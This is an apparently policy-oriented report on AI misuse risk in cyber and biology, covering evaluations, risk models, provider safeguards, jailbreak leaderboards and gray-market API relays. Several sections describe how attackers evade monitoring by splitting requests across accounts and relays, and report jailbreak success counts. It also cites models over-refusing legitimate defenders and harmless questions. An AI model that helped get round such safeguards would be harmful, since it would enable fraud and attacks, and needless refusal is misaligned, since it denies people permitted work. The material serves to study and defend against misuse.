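The model's success rate also varied by skill: 40% for evading detection and attribution, 30% for developing malware, 11% for gathering information and 6% for exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also found that existing evaluations paid much more attention to exploitation than to evasion, the skill at which this model did best.

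### How the results changed in 2026

The Gemini scores date from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* (2026). The institute didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

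Some newer tests also cover more of the pathway. One example is a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model must carry out a series of connected steps. Because a failure early in the range affects what the model can do later, evaluators don't have to guess how those steps depend on one another. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, reported in 2026 that Mythos was the first model to complete every step in one such range and that GPT-5.5 performed similarly. A range still leaves out parts of a real crime, such as collecting the money and avoiding arrest.

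As models improve, the bottleneck can move. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how finding software flaws is changing from slow expert work into a task that attackers and defenders can automate on a large scale, which leaves defenders with many more flaws to fix. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can start exploiting systems that haven't installed it, so defence depends heavily on how quickly thousands of organisations update their software. In the invented chain, raising the third step from 0.1 to 0.8 would likewise make the second step, at 0.2, the bottleneck. Analysts who measured bottlenecks in 2025 therefore need to measure them again.

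### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Tests of a model alone can't show whether an inexperienced person would succeed with its help. Hong and colleagues studied this in an eight-week laboratory trial from June to August 2025. Their 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off.

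Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used non-pathogenic materials and kept the tasks biologically separate. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group it came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

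So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers then combined the results from all five tasks, in an analysis they hadn't planned before the trial, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore fairly likely, but there is some chance of no benefit or a small loss. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same analysis estimated that AI made success 1.32 times as likely, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing the 1.42 estimate to claim that AI nearly triples success on the sequence would therefore be wrong.

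The clearest differences were in partial progress. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

In molecular cloning, by contrast, participants with AI requested their first materials earlier but were no more likely to request the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents. As in the invented chain, help with an early step made little difference while a later step was still hard.

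Hong and colleagues suggest that ordinary biology tests may overstate how much a model helps novices. Experts write the questions, and an expert can spot a bad answer or ask a better follow-up when a novice often can't. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because people learn some manual skills better by watching.

Participants in the trial also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous process, as they would in a real pathway. Most of the models they used were available by June 2025, although GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available before the trial ended. Newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that held people back, and users may have learned to get more out of them. The researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what advanced AI can do. For the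 same reason, the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's later decision to treat Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known weapons.

### From test scores to expected losses

Companies' danger thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different parts of a pathway. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects several examples. Magic's threshold was a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. Meta's 2025 framework referred to flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. OpenAI proposed and later dropped a threshold of more than doubling an operator's productivity on important tasks. xAI's threshold was a final harm of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To compare the first three with xAI's, someone has to estimate how cheaper or faster attacks would change the total harm.

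SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers scored companies' safety frameworks, has tried to make this connection for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by powerful states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

Expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

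The chance of success itself depends on a chain of steps. The team took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and kept only those an attacker had to complete in the scenario.

For each scenario, the researchers first used past incidents, published security data and expert review to estimate the losses if AI gave attackers negligible help. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve a test task of a given difficulty. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

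Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of test difficulty, giving 50 estimates, and revised them after discussing them with the others. To cover the remaining scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's range of uncertainty and multiplied them to produce a range of possible annual losses.

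Access to the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained all the increases, so a developer who looked only at the chance of success would miss cases where AI mainly attracts more attackers or makes each attack more damaging.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall probably also comes from the method, because their ranges were narrower than those in the original estimates, which lowered the averages.

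The results depend heavily on who makes the estimates. In the small-business scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Disagreements grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If one expert's estimate of each of the four quantities is twice another's, their totals differ by a factor of 16.

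*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) faces similar problems in a separate model of the harm that attackers could cause with Mythos Preview. One input is Mythos Preview's success in six of ten attempts at a cyber range, whereas an earlier evaluation found three successes in ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate in any case, since six successes are compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. The calculation also depends on how much harm cyberattacks already cause each year, for which the paper tries values from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

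Some critics doubt that such detailed models are worth the effort. In an online discussion of SaferAI's approach, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one argued that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are weak evidence of its likely impact and that asking experts directly about the final outcome would probably work better. The SaferAI team agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the method's main limitation and said it was adding evidence from cyber ranges and real incidents.

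A direct estimate of the total might well be as good, but it wouldn't show which step to work on. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) gives the example of analysts who break an attack into steps and discover that one of them, moving through a large codebase, almost always fails without AI, so they know which ability to test for. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain numbers because experts can then see exactly where they disagree, but they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

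Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full use of a model's dangerous abilities, which is the most important limitation for the study of access routes. They suggest that later versions of their models could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That chance would differ between a monitored account, a reseller and a downloaded model. An average across routes would be misleading, because an attacker who can choose needs only the easiest one. Their models also treat each step as a complete success or failure, and leave out new defences that people might adopt in response.

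### The missing evidence

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop on the subject, identifies fragmentation as the main obstacle to progress. Researchers produce capability tests, arguments that particular systems are safe, and partial estimates of risk, but these don't fit together into a full account of how a capability leads to harm.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) drew on consultations with more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Its priorities included "implications analysis", which means finding ways to link specific AI capabilities to their effects on society and cybersecurity. This ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness, a measure that combined importance, the effort required and how much others were already doing, but it wasn't in the top ten for importance alone.

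The ranking reflects the judgement of a small group, since 14 people scored the priorities at a workshop and seven others assessed how hard each would be to carry out. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells security testing. They disclosed that some of the recommendations could benefit the company, but did not name implications analysis as one of them.

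Some of the missing evidence will be hard to get. Researchers can't run trials with a state's spies the way they can with student volunteers. Murray and colleagues found that public data on failed attacks were especially scarce, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims can report only the attacks they notice. Without those data, analysts can't calculate how often each step fails. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information and incident sharing second in importance. If companies shared failed attempts too, analysts could replace some of their guesses with observed success rates.

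## Direct access through accounts and APIs

When someone uses a model through an account or an API, the company running the server can check the customer, the request and the reply. The chance of getting unrestricted access this way depends on how well these checks work. Murray and colleagues left the chance of getting unrestricted access out of their loss estimates.

### How a request passes through a hosted service

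Suppose the fraud group opens a paid account and asks a model to write a notice in the style of a bank. If the developer uses all the common safeguards, the group has to get past four of them before the group sees a reply. Two more steps may follow.

| Stage | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Banned customers, false documents, suspicious payments | A stolen account, or a real person with a hidden purpose |
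| Input classifier | Openly dangerous requests and known tricks for getting round safeguards | A request that looks ordinary on its own |
| The model itself | Harmful aims that are clear from the conversation | Aims that the customer hides or pursues elsewhere |
| Output classifier | Dangerous content in a reply, even if the request looked innocent | A reply that is harmful only in combination with others |
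| Later review | Patterns across days, sessions and accounts | Anything that nobody stored or connected |
| Action against the account | Sometimes more about the customer, who may have to explain the activity | A return under another name |

The first four stages can stop the group from getting an answer, but the last two can only limit what the group does next, because it already has the earlier answers.

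Later review is mostly automated. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees can't read retained business conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one if, for example, an automated system has flagged it, and every access goes into a log they can't alter.

A customer suspected of misuse may also get a chance to explain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company may email a customer to ask about possible violations, and may suspend access if the customer breaks AWS's terms or doesn't reply.

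### Harmful work split into ordinary requests

A fraud group can ask for things that real banks also need, such as a polite notice or a translation, so a classifier that judges each request on its own is unlikely to block them.

Weak evidence from many requests can add up. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and a fraudster's account is twice as likely as any other to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the account belongs to a fraudster is about 0.02%. If each further request is independent evidence of the same strength, the odds double every time. The chance reaches 9% after ten requests and 77% after 15, when the developer would have good reason to investigate. But if the fraudster spreads the 15 requests evenly over three accounts that nobody connects, the chance for each account is only 0.3%.

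Real requests are rarely independent. A bank's own staff would also send many such requests together, so the evidence would build up more slowly than in this example. A developer that relied on the simple calculation would accuse innocent customers.

Anthropic similarly says it stores conversations because its classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by examining many requests together. In September 2026, it reported an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents. This is the company's own account of the misuse it has seen, and it doesn't show how much misuse its systems miss when the work is split across requests.

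Stolen accounts are hard to spot for the same reason. The account belongs to a real company that has passed every check, and the thief's requests can look ordinary individually. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen business credentials, which it finds difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

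### Customers whose conversations nobody keeps

Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, want zero data retention, which means the developer checks requests and replies as they pass through but doesn't store them. Anthropic makes exceptions for legal duties and for combating misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It can therefore see that an account has triggered several warnings, but it can't search past conversations that triggered none, which is where a harmful task split into innocent-looking requests would be.

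On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, on every platform that offers them. Nothing changed for people on its consumer plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Its other models kept their existing terms, so the zero-retention gap remained for those models.

Anthropic argued that it needed to keep data for "a meaningful period of time", but Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) pointed out that the company didn't explain why that meant 30 days. Automated review will have only part of the evidence about any operation that lasts longer than the retention period.

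Anthropic also admitted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models. In August it was testing a system called Private Safety Processing (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined warning, while the customer keeps zero retention.

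In September, Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for eligible customers until it could offer them a replacement. For those customers, this reopened the gap the company had closed in June. The eligibility rules limit who can use the exception, but they don't stop someone who has stolen an eligible customer's credentials.

### Models on another company's cloud

When Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became available on Bedrock in June, AWS required customers to let it share their data with the models' developer. InfoQ (2026) reported that this was awkward for businesses that had chosen Bedrock to keep their data within AWS.

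AWS has since changed the arrangement. Under the current rules in its *Data retention*, AWS keeps Fable conversations for up to 30 days, does any human review itself, and shares none of the content with Anthropic. Customers no longer have to trust a second company with their data, but Anthropic's staff, who know the model best, can't examine how Bedrock customers use it.

Google Cloud also stores retained Claude conversations in its own environment. If the fraud group divided its work between Anthropic's platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, each company would hold only part of the evidence and none could read all of it, just as nobody could connect the three accounts in the invented example.

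Coverage on Bedrock also depends on the model. AWS keeps all Fable traffic, but for OpenAI's proprietary models it keeps only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Keeping less is better for privacy, but it can leave out requests that look harmless on their own. AWS doesn't retain conversations with Claude Opus 4.8 at all. Its list of models that require human review includes three versions of Fable but not Opus 5.5, which Anthropic treats as having reached its CB-1 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers can still block individual requests to a model that isn't on the list.

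### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic opened Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), its replacement for zero retention, to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026. The customer stores the conversations, and automated systems search them for patterns of misuse.

A request first goes through the usual real-time safeguards. The service then moves the request and reply to cloud storage that the customer controls and deletes its own temporary copies. The customer holds the encryption keys and sets the access rules. According to Metz, customers must keep the data for 30 days, and the cloud service occasionally runs 15-minute scans using Anthropic's software. The software looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, signs of stolen credentials, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

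If the software finds something suspicious, it creates a record called a Safety Case. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the record includes the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. The customer's security team investigates and has seven days to respond. Anthropic also receives an alert and some data about the monitoring, but can't read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

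| | Zero retention | 30-day retention | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps conversations for safety monitoring | Nobody | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer |
| Can software compare requests over time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can review flagged conversations | Nobody | Approved Anthropic or cloud staff | The customer's staff |
| What Anthropic receives on its own platform | Classifier results | Conversations, which staff can open in limited cases | Alerts and monitoring data |

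EFS closes much of the gap for an honest customer with a capable security team. If someone steals the company's credentials, the team can check whether its own employees sent the suspicious requests, which might be hard for Anthropic. But the alerts help little if the team ignores them, and seven days is a long time if an attack is already under way.

A dishonest customer is harder to deal with. If the fraud group obtained EFS through a front company, the detailed warning would go to the fraudsters. Anthropic would get its own alert that a case needed attention, but it couldn't check a false explanation from them against the conversations. The protection therefore depends partly on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

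It is also unclear how much a customer's reviewers can see. Abdullahi says they review the flagged transcripts, but Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that the customer's staff can't directly read the stored safety records. If both are right, a company may need separate conversation logs to investigate an alert.

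EFS excludes some Claude features and data, including uploaded files, the results of requests sent in batches, and session data from Claude Managed Agents, a service for running AI agents. Other safeguards may still apply to these. Under its older zero-retention agreements, for example, Anthropic keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them. Customers who turn on EFS still have to check each feature separately.

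Anthropic developed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every U.S. bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Their involvement is good evidence that EFS meets the needs of large companies, but not that the monitoring catches attackers. Anthropic's announcement gives no detection rate or false alarm rate.

### How safeguards compare across providers

A group that one developer blocks can try another developer's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested how much difference this might make. In the week of 13 July 2026, it compared how well four leading models resisted jailbreaks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

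The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and these could be combined in more than 100 million ways. It tested 1,000 random combinations on each model, and another 500 that experts had put together. It called a combination "universal" if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of the five areas.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
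|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

For the two models that resisted every combination, the team calculated the minimum that an attacker using the same method would probably have to pay. Costs differed by more than a hundredfold across the four models, and other ways of estimating them changed the amounts but not the ranking. These costs cover only getting past a model's safeguards, not the rest of the pathway.

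A model's safeguards could be strong in one area and weak in others. The experts' combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had a similar or larger number. Random and expert combinations tended to succeed in the same areas, so for these two models even a low-effort random search gave a good indication of where the safeguards were weak.

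Universal jailbreaks may exist even though the team found none. If the 1,000 random combinations were representative, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or several hundred thousand of the 100 million possibilities. The team also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful. However, a provider that reviewed activity across requests might notice such a search and close the account before it found a jailbreak.

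Based on the results, Timm and colleagues proposed that developers should, at minimum, use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably produce practical help with these threats. A model could meet this standard and still be insecure, but failing it would show that the developer hadn't matched defences that others already describe publicly and use in their products. The team recommends several independent layers, such as separate filters for requests and replies, so that one can catch what another misses.

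SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has measured how models respond to dangerous questions when nobody tries to trick them. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models from ten developers. Fifteen experts wrote the 542 prompts, which fall into three groups:

- 249 concern the most dangerous information, which models should refuse to give anyone.
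- 149 concern research that has legitimate uses but that someone could misuse. Models should refuse these for the general public but answer them for verified researchers.
- 144 are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects. Models should always answer these.

Refusal rates on the first two groups combined ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the models that seldom refused were old or small. The best open-weight model refused less than half. On the harmless prompts, almost every model answered nearly everything, and the lowest score was 75%. The most cautious models refused more of the harmless questions, but these were mostly close to dangerous subjects, so developers may be able to reduce the problem by defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions more precisely.

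Some scores changed considerably within three months. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added checks to its API, with no effect on harmless questions. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous prompts, while Claude Opus 4.8 barely changed. A score therefore applies to a service at a particular time, and a developer can strengthen or weaken that service's safeguards without releasing a new model.

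The two projects measure different things. A model that refuses every plain question may still answer when jailbroken, and SecureBio lists jailbreak resistance as future work. Neither project tests whether a provider can detect harmful work spread over many ordinary requests.

### Why one provider's weakness affects the others

Another invented example shows how much the weakest safeguard matters. Suppose an attacker can use four equally capable models, whose safeguards have a 99%, 99%, 90% and 40% chance of stopping the attack. If the attacker tries all four and the results are independent, the chance that every safeguard stops the attack is about 35% (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.4), so the attacker gets help from at least one model about 65% of the time.

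The attacker still succeeds 64% of the time if one of the best providers raises its figure from 99% to 99.9%, but only 21% of the time if the weakest raises its figure from 40% to 90%. The strongest provider can therefore spend a great deal on its own service and barely reduce the total risk.

This calculation exaggerates the effect if the models aren't equally capable. An attacker who has to use a worse model may fail at a later step, so a developer whose model has a unique capability has good reason to guard it well, even if competitors' safeguards are weak. But such a lead may not last long. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead in capability of open-weight models, which anyone can run without an account.

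Competition can make the problem worse. Anthropic's data retention rule gave it more evidence of misuse but also gave customers a reason to choose another supplier. If attackers are among those who leave, the stricter developer may see less misuse while the total stays about the same.

### Managed access for verified users

A single set of restrictions can't suit everyone, because a security engineer testing a hospital's network and a criminal planning to break into it may ask the same question. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that leading models were often refusing requests from many defenders. Managed access deals with this by giving people different levels of capability according to their identity, their purpose and the risk of the tool.

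OpenAI describes Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security work, as a framework based on identity and trust that gives verified defenders more help while still restricting some dangerous requests. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to be more permissive about security work.

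In August 2026, OpenAI divided access through Daybreak, its wider cybersecurity programme, into two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for authorised defensive work, such as finding flaws, analysing malware and checking that fixes work. Its members use general-purpose models that keep some safeguards. Daybreak Red is for more advanced defensive work and for offensive tasks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

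These specialised models aren't necessarily much more capable than the ordinary ones. OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. The small difference suggests that verified users benefit mainly from fewer refusals. A stolen account in such a programme could be far more valuable to an attacker than an ordinary one, so providers have to keep verifying customers after they join.

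Managed access can also extend to people the developer hasn't verified. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that in June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in the products they sell. This spreads the benefits to organisations without their own security experts, but OpenAI may have to rely on the security companies to know their customers and to limit what those customers can do with the products.

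With Opus 4.7, Anthropic began automatically blocking requests that suggested prohibited or high-risk security work. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, as described in Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*.

### The argument over identity checks

Managed access requires developers to know who their customers are. Some people want governments to require this more widely, through "know your customer" rules like those for banks. Identity checks can help a developer link accounts that belong to the same person, keep out banned customers, and judge requests whose purpose isn't clear from the text.

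The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, argued against broad rules of this kind in November 2026, partly because the categories would be vague. "Cyber-related activity" could include testing a network, researching flaws or routinely installing fixes. Developers who faced penalties for missing a dangerous customer would report every borderline case, and investigators would have too many reports to read.

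A rule can avoid much of this vagueness by applying to a specific capability. For example, it could require checks before someone uses a model with fewer restrictions on offensive security work, but not for ordinary programming. OpenAI's two tiers work roughly like this. Developers would still have to decide some difficult cases, but they already do so whenever a classifier blocks a request, and verification lets legitimate users get past the block.

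Cato's privacy objection is harder to answer. A developer's records could reveal a customer's plans or its clients' unfixed security flaws, and records from thousands of customers would be a valuable target for thieves. Researchers and journalists might also stop asking legitimate questions if they thought the government could read them. EFS shows that a developer can monitor for misuse without keeping the conversations themselves, and developers can check customers' identities without recording everything they ask. But EFS is available only to eligible organisations, and developers that check identities may still have to store identity documents, which thieves also want.

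Cato also worries that the checks would hurt innovation, because small companies might avoid security work to escape the paperwork, while large AI companies could easily afford it and would face less competition. The burden would be much smaller if the checks applied only to the most capable tools, since most start-ups wouldn't need those tools. OpenAI's plan to verify thousands of individuals also suggests that applicants don't need a large compliance department. These points don't answer Cato's concern if the rule covers everyone who uses AI for anything related to security.

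Cato also doubts that the checks would catch criminals, because dishonest customers would lie. It points to U.S. bank reporting, which in one year cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service. An AI user avoiding the rules could split work among accounts and providers or use an open-weight model. Cato would first try heavier penalties, better enforcement and stronger cybersecurity.

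The bank figures cover investigations by only one agency and leave out any crimes that the reports deterred, so they can't show the system's full value. Identity checks can also be useful without stopping everyone, if they make it slower and more expensive for a banned customer to return. Cato itself notes that U.S. authorities have little power over criminals abroad, which weakens the case for heavier penalties as well as for identity checks. Its point about open-weight models is stronger, because account checks do little to prevent harms when an attacker can get equally good help from a downloaded model.

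Cato accepts that identity checks may make sense when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, so much of the disagreement is about how far to extend the checks. There is a reasonable case for checks where a hosted model offers dangerous help that people can't easily get elsewhere. The case is much weaker for ordinary uses, where checks burden many legitimate customers and attackers have plenty of alternatives.

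## Resellers, relays and other brokers of access

An identity check can establish who opened an account, but not who is using it. Many people reach a model through an intermediary, and how much the developer knows about them depends on the kind of intermediary.

| Intermediary | Who holds the account with the developer | What the developer knows about the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised cloud marketplace, such as Amazon Bedrock | The cloud company or its customer, under agreed terms | What the terms allow the cloud company to share |
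| Lawful aggregator, which offers several developers' models through one API | Usually the aggregator | Often only that the request came through the aggregator, unless it passes on more |
| Unauthorised relay | Someone whose account the relay operator has bought, borrowed or created | Almost nothing, and what it does know may be false |
| Broker who supplies only an account or a means of payment | A borrowed or invented customer | A false identity, but a true record of what the user asks |

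Aggregators and relays are technically similar, since both forward requests to a developer, but they differ in their agreements and in what they disclose. OpenRouter, for example, is an aggregator that discloses where it sends requests. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow API" for a service that bypasses regional restrictions, sells access on its own credentials and doesn't document where requests go.

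When a broker supplies only an account, the buyer uses the model directly after the sale. The developer has the wrong name for the buyer but can still link everything the buyer does on the account. With a relay, the developer usually also loses the ability to link each user's activity.

### How the relay market works

In May 2026, Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in access to Claude in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell it. Chinese developers call the relays that provide this access "transfer stations", and many of the relays advertise openly. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants were selling access to Claude, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

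The trade has three layers. Upstream suppliers provide accounts, phone numbers, payment cards and identity documents. Relay operators run the servers, take customers' money and replace accounts that Anthropic closes. The customers are downstream, and include smaller resellers who buy access wholesale and sell it on. Qian found that almost nobody runs the whole chain. If one relay closes, its suppliers and customers can therefore move to another.

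Relays typically charge 1 yuan for usage officially priced at $1. At about seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of roughly 86%. Qian identifies three sources of income that make such prices possible.

The first is a markup on cheaply obtained access. Operators share subscriptions among several customers, resell unused allowances and use discounts. Some accounts are paid for with stolen cards, though Qian couldn't establish how many.

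Operators can also cheat their customers by supplying a cheaper model than advertised or by inflating the number of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. If a relay charges 14% of the official price per token but a task uses three times as many tokens, the customer pays 42% of the official cost. Some of the extra use may be accidental, because a relay that keeps changing accounts loses the savings that developers offer on repeated text.

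The last source is the customers' data. Every request and reply passes through the operator's server, and records of a skilled programmer working with Claude could be valuable for training another model. Several Chinese developers have claimed that operators make their real profit from these records. Qian couldn't verify whether operators systematically sell them, or to whom.

The customers include professors, students, technology workers, hobbyists and companies. Most of the uses Qian describes are ordinary, such as programming, but her profiles come from informal conversations, so they can't show what share of customers have harmful aims. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that Mandiant, another security company, has linked some of the same relay programs to a hacking group it tracks. The group may not have bought access from a commercial relay, because anyone can run these programs privately.

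### Effects on the developer's safeguards

If the fraud group buys access from a relay, the developer's identity check applies to whoever opened the relay's account. The developer may correctly verify that person and still learn nothing about the group. The consequences could be worse for managed access, because many unverified customers could share the privileges of one verified account if it ended up in a relay's pool.

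Bans have less effect because they remove an account but not the customer. Qian says suppliers can help set up a replacement within hours. Bans still cost the operator money. Suppose a relay serves 2,000 customers through 100 accounts, each of which costs $20 to replace. If the developer closes every account after a month, replacements cost $1 per customer per month. If it closes them ten times as fast, replacements cost $10. A student might give up at that price, but a profitable fraud group probably wouldn't. Faster bans can therefore shrink the market while leaving many of its most dangerous customers in place.

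Relays most weaken monitoring that compares requests over time. A relay that spreads one customer's requests over many accounts leaves little evidence on any of them, as with the fraudster who used three unconnected accounts. The developer may realise that the accounts belong to the same relay, but their combined traffic comes from hundreds or thousands of people. The developer can justify closing the accounts for breaking its terms without ever learning that one customer was committing fraud.

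Qian makes a similar point about Clio, a system Anthropic uses to find patterns across many conversations. Clio once helped the company identify a network of accounts producing spam, but spam's volume and repetition make it much easier to notice than a harmful task divided among accounts.

Some safeguards keep working when a relay forwards requests to the genuine model. The developer's servers still produce the reply, so the model can still refuse, and classifiers can still block a dangerous request or answer. Qian's claim that the relay operator controls inference, the process of running the model, is therefore too strong in this case. A relay mainly weakens the safeguards that depend on knowing who the customer is or what that customer did before. But if the operator secretly substitutes another developer's model, none of the first developer's safeguards apply.

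The relay operator may hold evidence that the developer lacks, but an operator who already breaks the developer's terms has little reason to report a suspicious customer. Okta, which sells identity software, points out that an operator can see all the prompts it forwards and could leak or sell them. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of State Security gave developers a similar warning in June 2026 about privacy breaches and illicit data trading.

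### What researchers have measured

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, began with papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched public code for these and similar services. In total, it found 17 services used in 187 papers, including 116 accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

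Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four had stopped operating by the time the team wrote up its results. A developer trying to enforce a contract with these businesses would often struggle to find out whom to contact.

The team then tested three of the services in detail by comparing their replies with those of the official APIs. The largest performance gap was 47.21%. On a medical test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's API but about 37% through the shadow APIs.

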